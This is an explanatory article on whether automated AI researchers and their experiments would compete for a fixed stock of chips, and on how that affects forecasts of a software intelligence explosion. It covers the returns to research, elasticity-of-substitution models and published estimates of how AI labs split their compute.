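# Competition for compute between automated AI researchers and their experiments

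## How AI could improve itself on a fixed stock of chips

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better software alone, while the stock of chips stays fixed. The wider idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine far better than people at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so could design a machine better than itself.

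*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops: AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or run the mines and factories that produce chips. A new chip factory takes years to build, and a new chip design would need many months of production before the new chips matched the existing stock. The software loop runs entirely on computers, and its main delay is training a new frontier model, which takes about three months. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect the software loop to start first.

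AI already does some of that work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from the AI company Anthropic. AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%.

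The software loop adds no chips, however. AI systems that do research must share the available computing power, or compute, with the experiments they run. Much of the dispute over a software intelligence explosion concerns how much progress is possible with a fixed amount of compute.

### The feedback loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the argument at length in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They use "software" to mean everything in an AI system except the hardware: the structure of the network, the training algorithm, the data, and the prompts and surrounding tools that get more out of a finished model. One measure of software progress is algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. They estimate that this efficiency doubles about every six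 months.

Human researchers produced most of those gains. If AI could do every task in their job, a company could run automated researchers, meaning copies of an AI system that do the work of human AI researchers. They might find a way to run the same system on half the compute, which would let the same chips run twice as many copies, or a way to make each copy more capable. Either improvement would let them do more research the next month, and the software would improve again.

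Diminishing returns have the opposite effect, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show how the two effects combine. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four need four and a half months for the eighteen, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

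Progress speeds up instead if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The second doubling then takes a month and a half, and the third little more than a month. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Real software can't improve infinitely, but its progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

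### Returns to software research

Eth and Davidson express that dividing line as a single number, the returns to software research, or r. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort (all the work ever done in the field) doubles. A gain in capability also counts as one doubling if it raises the AI systems' research output as much as doubling their efficiency would.

Each doubling of software requires 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, and therefore 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the previous doubling. The workforce also doubles each time, which halves the time a given amount of effort takes. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before.

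If r = 0.7, the formula gives 1.35, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If the first takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If r = 3, the formula gives 0.63, so each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the four after the first month take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r = 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. In every case r must eventually fall, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do.

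Even in the slow case, with r = 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson consider that roughly comparable to the current yearly improvement of leading systems, which also comes from more and better chips.

Eth and Davidson estimate r from how fast efficiency grew in the past, compared with the number of researchers working on it. They rely mostly on Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. For image recognition, Epoch found a median of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other fields ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. Eth and Davidson then adjust upwards by perhaps a factor of two for improvements made after the main training, such as prompting and fine-tuning, and by perhaps another factor of two for new capabilities.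 Their best guess is about 1 to 4. Much of the upper part of that range depends on the two adjustments, and the evidence for them is thin. The first is based on an informal estimate from Anthropic and the second on judgement.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives newer, slightly lower central estimates of r, between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, full automation would make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. But in two of the three subfields, the 90% interval extends below 1.

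All of this acceleration has to come from the growing workforce. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider the case where the amount of research labour stays constant while algorithms improve. Historical estimates, including Eth and Davidson's, imply that the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would not rise in this case, because better algorithms do not make the next ones easy enough to find. The argument therefore depends on how many automated researchers the chips can support.

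### Counting the automated researchers

Training a frontier model takes vastly more compute than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson use this gap to estimate that, in early 2025, the chips that had trained a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second.

The number of copies that a developer can run on its training chips rises as models grow. Under the usual rules for training language models, a developer with 100 times as much training compute trains a model ten times as large on ten times as much data. Each copy then needs ten times as much compute to run, but the developer has 100 times as many chips, so it can run ten times as many copies. On this reasoning, the chips used to train one frontier model could run many millions of copies within a few years. Eth and Davidson expect that by the time AI can automate AI research,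 the copies' total output will equal that of millions of top human researchers.

Eth and Davidson caution that the first automated researchers might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect that phase to be short because efficiency improves so quickly.

In 2026, Chan and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, used a method from Epoch AI to make a new estimate of how many automated researchers OpenAI could run. OpenAI has enough inference compute (chips for running trained models) to generate around ten trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing ten trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million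 researchers, and they allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction.

In both counts, the automated researchers use a whole block of chips, leaving no capacity on them for other work. In the 2025 version, they use the chips that have just finished training a model. In the 2026 version, they use all the compute OpenAI has for running its models, including the customers' share.

### Three uses for one stock

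A company that automates its research needs inference compute to run the automated researchers, experimental compute to test their ideas, and training compute for the final training run of the next model. Many of the improvements the automated researchers find don't benefit the researchers themselves until that run finishes. When the stock of chips is fixed, running more automated researchers leaves fewer chips for experiments and training, a tradeoff that doesn't arise with human researchers because they don't need chips to think.

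Experiments already use much of AI companies' compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with under 10% going to the final training runs of released models. Final runs accounted for about 23% of this spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclose it in their stock market filings. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models. These are shares of money, and experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do, so the split in calculations may be less lopsided.

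Running models for customers also uses compute. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference. A company could move chips from serving customers to running automated researchers, but it would lose revenue that pays for the chips.

Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the historical data behind r comes from years in which compute grew quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more and larger experiments. Growth in compute also kept letting researchers look for algorithms at new scales, where improvements were easy to find, and a fixed stock of chips would end this. Eth and Davidson list ways around the shortage, including smaller and better-designed experiments, and then lower their best guess for r from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2. The lower end applies if progress requires large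 experiments, and the upper end applies if prompting and similar methods can yield large gains.

The new range is centered on 1 in proportional terms, and their forecast is close to even odds. In a footnote, they give a 30% to 60% probability that a software intelligence explosion would occur if hardware stayed constant from the moment AI automated AI research and no social factors prevented it. They were reluctant to give a number because they feared readers would anchor on it. Davidson and colleagues likewise give a probability of about 50% that the software loop would sustain acceleration by itself.

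Eth and Davidson do not model the division of chips anywhere in the report. In their toy model, all the chips run researchers, and writing a paper uses no compute beyond the researcher's own. In another footnote, they leave modelling progress as dependent on both researchers and compute to a more sophisticated analysis. Their reduction of r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 is therefore a judgement that fixed hardware roughly halves r. The reduction could easily be larger. Ho and Whitfill treat compute as contributing about two thirds of research output, which cuts the returns to researchers alone by a factor of three and puts them below 1. Dividing Eth and Davidson's 1–4 by three would give roughly 0.3–1.3.

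Later work has the same gap. Chan and colleagues leave compute limits out of their equations for simplicity. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), "compute" refers only to the fixed stock that runs automated researchers. A note for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), by two of the economists who worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, does list inference compute, training compute and experiments as separate factors that could make an acceleration fizzle, but the two economists don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

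### A formula for researchers and experiments

To go beyond a rough correction to r, one needs to know how far extra researchers can make up for missing experiments. Economists ask the same thing about workers and machines, and they answer it with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a common one to AI research:

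F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the effective research effort, K is the experimental compute, and L is the number of researchers, human and automated. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute relative to researchers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one input replaces the other, and is constant in this formula, whatever the mix of the two. Davidson uses ρ instead of σ, but either can be calculated from the other.

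When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the inputs are complements. Adding researchers then increases the rate of progress up to a limit that only more experimental compute can raise. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson considers σ = 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing, which gives a ρ of about −0.4. With equal weights on both inputs, unlimited researchers would make software progress at most about six times faster than at the start.

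When σ is above 1, ρ is positive and the inputs are substitutes, so enough researchers can make up for any shortage of experiments. Between these cases, at σ = 1 and ρ = 0, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). Adding researchers can still raise the effort without limit, but the gains are weaker than when σ is above 1. With equal weights, doubling the effort takes four times as many researchers.

Whitfill and Wu then let the number of automated researchers grow in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, on a fixed amount of inference compute. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that r, measured for research effort as a whole, exceed 1. If σ is 1, r must exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 with equal weights and 3 if compute has a weight of two thirds. If σ is below 1, no value of r is high enough. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next one so much easier that a constant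 number of human researchers could set one off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Davidson later described the report with Eth as having assumed ρ = 0 (σ = 1). That fits their method, because a fixed amount of experimental compute reduces r by the same fraction for any number of researchers only if σ = 1. If σ is lower, the returns keep shrinking as the workforce grows, and a single corrected value of r will be too high for the later stages. Whitfill and Wu separate experimental, inference and training compute but hold each constant, whereas a real company could move chips between uses.

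## Dividing chips between automated researchers and experiments

A company with a fixed stock of chips can expand its automated workforce by moving chips to the researchers from experiments or training. It can also improve its software so that each chip runs more researchers, or better ones, without taking any chips from experiments. A software intelligence explosion relies on this second method. With either method, a larger workforce usually leaves less experimental compute per researcher.

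### The best split

Whitfill and Wu's formula is enough to calculate the best division of chips. To keep the calculation simple, suppose there is no training or human staff, and every chip runs either automated researchers or experiments. Let s be the share of chips that runs researchers, and a the research labour each chip supplies. If the whole stock counts as 1, the workforce is L = a × s and the experimental compute is K = 1 − s.

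The company should move chips to researchers as long as a chip adds more to research effort there than in experiments. At the best split, the last chip adds the same amount in either use, which gives

s/(1 − s) = ((1 − γ)/γ)^σ × a^(σ − 1)

As before, γ is the weight on experiments and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Better software changes only the last factor, and σ determines whether that factor rises or falls. If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the researchers' share falls as each chip supplies more research labour.

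The table below uses equal weights and σ = 0.714, close to the manufacturing estimate that Davidson considers. It shows research effort relative to its level at a = 1.

| Research labour per chip (a) | Best share for researchers (s) | Research effort at the best split | Research effort with the split kept at half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 79% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 21% | 4.9 | 3.9 |
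| 10,000 | 6.7% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Unlimited | near 0% | 11.3 | 5.7 |

If software improves until each chip supplies 100 times as much research labour, the company does best to cut the researchers' share of chips from 50% to 21%. Its workforce is still 42 times as large as before, and its experiments have 58% more compute. Without the software improvement, raising the researchers' share from 50% to 90% would increase the workforce by 80% but reduce research effort by more than half.

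So if researchers and experiments are complements, the competition for chips eases as researchers need fewer chips to run, but experiments remain scarce. At a = 100, each researcher has about one twenty-seventh of the original experimental compute. Another hundredfold gain in a raises research effort only from 4.9 to 8.9 times its starting level, and even researchers that needed no chips couldn't raise it above 11.3 times. That ceiling is twice what it would be if no chips moved back to experiments, because moving them can at most double experimental compute. The objection is therefore stronger as a claim about how heavily research depends on experiments than as a claim that a growing workforce takes their chips.

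Competition for chips is strongest at the beginning, if the first automated researchers need as much compute to run as Eth and Davidson say they might. At a = 0.01, the best split gives researchers 79% of the chips, and research effort is only a twentieth of its level at a = 1. A real company would rely on its human staff at that stage.

At σ = 1, a drops out of the formula, so with equal weights researchers get half the chips however good the software becomes. Research effort then grows with the square root of a, rising 10-fold at a = 100 and 100-fold at a = 10,000. When σ is above 1, the researchers' share rises with a. If σ = 1.5, the share reaches 91% at a = 100 and 99% at a = 10,000, while research effort grows about 30-fold and 2,550-fold. Automated researchers crowd out experiments in that case, but only because they are a good substitute for experiments. Estimates of σ fall on both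 sides of 1.

The best share also measures how much the company gains from better researchers. Raising a by 1% has the same effect as giving the researchers 1% more chips without taking any from experiments. Since the researchers use a share s of the chips, research effort rises by s%. In the example with σ = 0.714, a 1% rise in a adds 0.5% to research effort at the start, 0.21% at a = 100 and 0.07% at a = 10,000.

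### Spreading chips over more tasks

Some evidence suggests that research labour per chip is rising. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much of this work. Some of the gain may come from newer chips, which a lab with a fixed stock would not have. AI has begun to contribute to the gains from software. OpenAI credits its model GPT-5.6 Sol with making several efficiency improvements autonomously, in a programme that included better caching and faster low-level code.

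More efficient AI and more capable AI have different effects on how chips are divided between automated researchers and experiments. Karthik Tadepalli, of the AI governance organisation GovAI, separates the two in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The paper models AI research as many tasks that complement one another. Human researchers can do all of them, while AI can do a share that grows as it improves. Tadepalli calls this share capability, and defines efficiency as the research output AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do.

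When AI learns a new research task, the company has to run that task on the same chips, which leaves less compute for each task already automated. Suppose the chips supply nine times as much research labour as the human staff. Automating more tasks then raises research output until AI can do 90% of them. Beyond 90%, each automated task would get less labour than each human one, so some staff would go back to working on automated tasks. Output then stays at ten times what the staff could produce alone, however many more tasks AI learns.

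Efficiency gains alone can't keep raising research output either, because the tasks that only humans can do eventually limit it. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks (not between researchers and experiments). With that value, if AI could do half the tasks, even unlimited efficiency would raise research output only about sixfold.

An explosion in this model therefore has two conditions. Efficiency and capability must both improve fast enough to overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1, much like r:

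- **Efficiency returns** are r for the efficiency of running models. Tadepalli estimates that this efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The resulting estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.
- **Capability returns** measure how quickly automation raises the limit that human-only tasks place on research. The estimate is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. It relies on METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that an AI system completes half the time. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

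Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Efficiency alone fell short in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in 7%. Tadepalli doesn't treat the 49% as a probability, because the simulations draw their inputs from ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. When the simulations are ranked by that speed, an explosion occurred in none of the slowest fifth and 85% of the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that speed range from about 9% a year, for improvements that work equally well at any scale, to more than threefold a year, based on the falling prices of open models.

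The model omits experimental compute, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Including it would make an explosion harder to reach unless research labor could easily substitute for experiments. Under Whitfill and Wu's conditions, efficiency returns of 1.07 would be enough for an explosion only if σ were above 1. If σ were 1 and labor and experiments had equal weights, the threshold would be 2, which is inside Tadepalli's interval but far above the central estimate.

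### How laboratories divide their compute

More public data exists on experiments than on automated researchers, but a key estimate is still uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 went to final training runs. This estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so spending for the last quarter was a projection. Epoch also had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread its reported research costs over.

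In their follow-up on MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. Without one family of models, MiniMax's share for final runs would drop from about 23% to 12%. All these figures cover periods before AI agents took on much of the research.

OpenAI gave a first indication of the change in July 2026, when it reported in its launch post *GPT‑5.6* (2026) that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. It didn't publish the share itself, but the share must have been 1% or less at the start of that period, since it can't exceed 100%.

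OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day by mid-August, at customer prices. Across the organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, so the agents had not obviously crowded out experiments. But OpenAI's compute had also grown, and with enough growth, automated researchers and experiments can both get more chips. Epoch AI puts the company's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 level. OpenAI still names compute as a limit on progress, and one that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

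The same disclosure shows that a laboratory can reassign chips quickly. In August, new security rules restricted work on Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. In the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, and a rise in work on other models offset about 85% of the decline. This reassignment was between models, not between researchers and experiments, but it suggests that a fixed split would poorly describe a real company.

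Anthropic has come closest to publishing the share of compute that automated researchers use. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July. If that category includes both the inference that ran the AI agents and the experiments they launched, the researchers' own share was smaller.

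A 100-fold rise in the researchers' share does not show that researchers and experiments are substitutes. The formula predicts a falling share if σ is below 1, but it describes a company that has already automated its research. OpenAI's agents were still taking over tasks from people, and during that change the share of compute that runs them would rise from almost nothing whatever the value of σ. A low share is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's 12% could mean that its agents need little compute, or that people still do most of the research.

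### The inference share and the strength of the feedback loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows why the missing data matters. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. They break the answer into how many extra copies of the AI the improvement is worth and how much research effort those copies would add.

The second part uses a standard result from economics. A company that spends well puts more into each input until the last dollar there adds as much output as a dollar spent elsewhere. The share of spending on each input then equals the percentage gain in output from 1% more of it, just as a 1% improvement in researchers raised research effort by s% in the worked example. If inference accounts for a tenth of research spending, including salaries, getting the work of 10% more copies adds only about 1% to research effort.

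For the first part, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Older estimates of the tradeoff between training a better model and running a model for longer imply that one index point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more inference compute. Multiplying this by inference's share of spending gives the gain in research effort per point. They had no data on that share when they wrote in mid-September 2026, but Anthropic published its snapshot two days later.

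They could still calculate how large the gain would need to be for progress to accelerate without more compute or staff. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they assume a return to research of 1. Each doubling of efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. A gain of that size would have to at least double research effort, which works out to about 15% more effort per point with continuous compounding. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

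The observed productivity gain was about 9% per index point. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose 16 points, and Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. It also covers only gains on human tasks, which are just part of research. But 9% is an average over a period in which the gain per point was probably rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

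The spending-share method gives a lower result. At 15% to 30% per index point, inference would need at least half of all research spending to reach the threshold. Anthropic's 12%, which is a share of compute and excludes salaries, would imply a gain of only 2% to 4% per point. But the method assumes that companies already spend the right amount on each input, which is doubtful when one company's share grew 100-fold in six months. If σ is below 1, the best share for inference will eventually fall as researchers become cheaper to run, and the feedback loop will weaken as that share falls.

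In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues treat inference efficiency as a separate field of research. Better methods for running models get more effective inference compute from the same chips, which speeds up further research on both inference and training better models. Together with the main loop, this second feedback loop could sustain an acceleration that the main loop couldn't sustain alone. The appendix leaves out experimental compute for simplicity.

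They consider this extra loop weak currently, because of a METR experiment on NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, counting both inference and experiments. If that pattern is general, running more copies soon stops helping, however cheap they are. But the agents' result comes from a single run on one narrow task.

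Newer evidence from Anthropic suggests a stronger effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's research has accelerated over the past year and attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the assessment that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, which is met when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much and the speedup is plausibly due to AI. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Doubled progress also falls short of a self-sustaining acceleration.

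Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the 80% leaves out part of compute's role. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy proportionally more compute to test their ideas. Counting this extra compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Tadepalli illustrates this with a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, the σ = 1 case. Doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by 46%. If Anthropic's stock of chips had been fixed, more of the same AI assistance would have produced a smaller acceleration.

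## Whether more researchers can make up for scarce experiments

If σ is 1 or more, extra researchers can always speed up progress, however scarce experiments are. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that AI research works this way. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they say they think research needs data from experiments as well as researcher effort. They accept that a software explosion might be about as likely as not if effort were the only input. But if effort and experiments are complements, an acceleration lasts only until experiments run short of compute, and continuing it requires making more chips.

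Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they pointed to Oberfield and Raval's (2014) estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing. They wrote that at that value, an explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. They added that programmers had automated much of their own work without dramatically accelerating science. METR's finding that AI had sped up Anthropic's research by October 2026 weakens that last argument, although Anthropic's compute was growing too.

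### How fixed compute limits the speed of progress

In the Forethought note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson restates the objection using the formula for researchers and experiments. If ρ is negative and experimental compute stays fixed, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With equal weights, the speed of progress therefore can't exceed (1/2)^(1/ρ) times today's. The table shows this maximum and the speed after a 900-fold increase in labour, a case Forethought asked AI researchers about in interviews.

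| ρ | σ | Speed with 900 times the labour | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | No limit |

Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum between about 2 and 100. The weights also change the maximum a great deal, though Davidson treats them as less important than ρ. If compute has a weight of two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the maximum at ρ = −0.2 drops from 32 to under 8.

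Acceleration would end well before progress reached its maximum speed. With equal weights, 1% more labour adds 0.5% to research effort at first, and less as labour grows. Progress accelerates only while that percentage gain multiplied by r, measured for research effort as a whole, is above 1. Eth and Davidson's range for r, before they allow for fixed hardware, includes 3. If r is 3 and the workforce grows in step with efficiency, acceleration ends once efficiency has improved about sixfold at ρ = −0.4, or 32-fold at ρ = −0.2. The sixfold figure is one way to arrive at Erdil and Barnett's "less than an order of magnitude", whose origin Davidson was unsure of.

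### Davidson's replies

Davidson doubts that estimates from other industries apply to AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by thousands or more. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range, which is a good reason to distrust any particular value of ρ. But the true limit is as likely to be tighter than the formula predicts as it is to be looser.

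Another reply is that substitution gets easier with time. Most studies measure effects within about a year of a change in labour. Over decades, σ = 1 fits economic growth well, and the economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because people invent production methods suited to whatever inputs they have. Davidson thinks fast automated researchers could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. They would still have to find out whether the new methods worked, and if that takes experiments, the reorganisation would also need scarce compute.

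Davidson gives an extreme example, tentatively credited to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which unlimited AI researchers do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and so replace experiments entirely. Davidson uses it only to show that no limit is absolute. It doesn't help a company with a fixed stock of chips, because an AI system uses far more computation to work through a multiplication in words than a chip needs to do it directly.

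Economic estimates also describe the effect of adding more workers, while an intelligence explosion would bring smarter and faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. This speedup is already slightly above the maximum of 5.7 at ρ = −0.4. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli similarly objects that standard growth models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

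But the limit remains if the formula measures researchers' quality instead of their number, because the maximum holds for any amount of research labour, however skilled. Better researchers can exceed it only if they learn more from each unit of experimental compute, for example by choosing more informative experiments or stopping failing ones early. The eight researchers' guess suggests that skill has this effect among people, but it is little evidence of how far the effect extends beyond the best human researchers.

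Davidson also finds the maximum speeds too low. Davidson considers a maximum below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because unlimited superintelligent researchers could optimise every part of the software, invent better algorithms and design better experiments. With equal weights, that rules out nearly all the economic estimates. The argument rests on Davidson's own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and someone who believes experiments limit progress has no reason to share the intuition. Davidson concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

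Finally, the formula assumes that progress stops if either input runs out. Davidson replies that AI can improve by several routes, including better prompting and tools, synthetic data and small experiments, and that only one of them has to avoid the compute limit. The argument would be strong if one route could go far by itself, but gains from prompting depend partly on the underlying model, and improving that model takes training. If the routes depend on one another in this way, the one that needs the most compute can still hold back the rest.

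Davidson also replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute would probably not block an explosion in its early stages, but could after a few orders of magnitude of progress. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) by five orders of magnitude in less than a year.

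That outcome would be impossible at the manufacturing value. Five orders of magnitude is about 17 doublings, which would take more than eight years at Eth and Davidson's rate of one every six months. Even at the maximum of 5.7 times that speed, with no diminishing returns, the 17 doublings would take about a year and a half.

### Where the formula starts

A commenter on Davidson's note objected that the formula treats the present as a special point. In one of the commenter's examples, a company has today's chips but only one researcher, Bob, who has average skill and thinks ten times more slowly than other people. If Bob applied the formula to his own situation, with ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, he would conclude that billions of superintelligent colleagues could make progress only about six times faster. Yet today's companies are already far more than six times faster than Bob would be. In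 the other example, a company has its present staff but only an abacus, and the same reasoning implies that modern chips could make it only about six times faster.

Davidson replied that equal weights would be wrong in both cases. Bob couldn't use the chips already there, so more compute would be worth almost nothing, as would extra staff at the company with the abacus. Today, companies pay high salaries for top researchers while their researchers ask for more compute, so both inputs must be valuable. Arithmetic supports Davidson. If Bob supplies a ten-thousandth of today's research labour, then under a formula with equal weights today and ρ = −0.4, his speed would be about 1/1,900 of the present speed, and unlimited colleagues could raise it more than 10,000-fold.

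The commenter's argument from history is harder to answer. The commenter estimates that the compute available for AI experiments grew by around eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour grew by three or four. If ρ were −0.4 and both inputs mattered equally now, then 1% more researchers at the start of that period would have added only about 0.01% to 0.025% to research effort, which is hard to believe. Davidson found this argument compelling and moved further towards a ρ above −0.2.

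Davidson thinks the argument is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the largest current training runs. Those runs have grown along with the stock of chips, so companies may not be able to run more near-frontier experiments than before. In that case the ratio of the two inputs has changed much less, and a low σ is easier to reconcile with the past.

### Estimates from AI companies

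Whitfill and Wu made a first estimate of σ from AI companies' own choices. They assembled 27 firm-years (one company in one year) from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that each company buys the cheapest mix of researchers and experimental compute that will do the research it wants. When chips become cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the company should use more compute per researcher, and σ measures how strongly it responds:

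ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/c) + constant

Here w is the wage and c is the price of compute. If σ = 1, halving the price of compute relative to wages doubles the compute per researcher, and the split of spending between researchers and compute stays the same. If compute per researcher more than doubles, the inputs are substitutes.

Compute became much cheaper over the period, and companies used so much more of it that its share of spending rose. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, which means that when the relative price of compute halves, compute per researcher rises about sixfold. At that value, an explosion would only require r to be greater than 1.

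They then replace experimental compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated as experimental compute divided by training compute. Chips became cheaper, but training runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they couldn't do without these experiments. The estimated σ is now −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, and no plausible r would be high enough for an explosion.

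The same companies therefore appear to treat compute as an excellent substitute for researchers or as no substitute at all, depending on what counts as an experiment. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the result. It does, which is evidence against the first version but doesn't show that the second is correct.

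The data can't settle the question, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for experimental compute. They assumed that it was always one third of training compute, a ratio that The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. The first estimate therefore measures how training compute per employee grew as chips became cheaper. The assumption is a worse problem for the second estimate, because it keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Once the regression controls for training compute, experimental compute no longer affects the estimate of σ, which depends only on how headcounts moved with wages and chip prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

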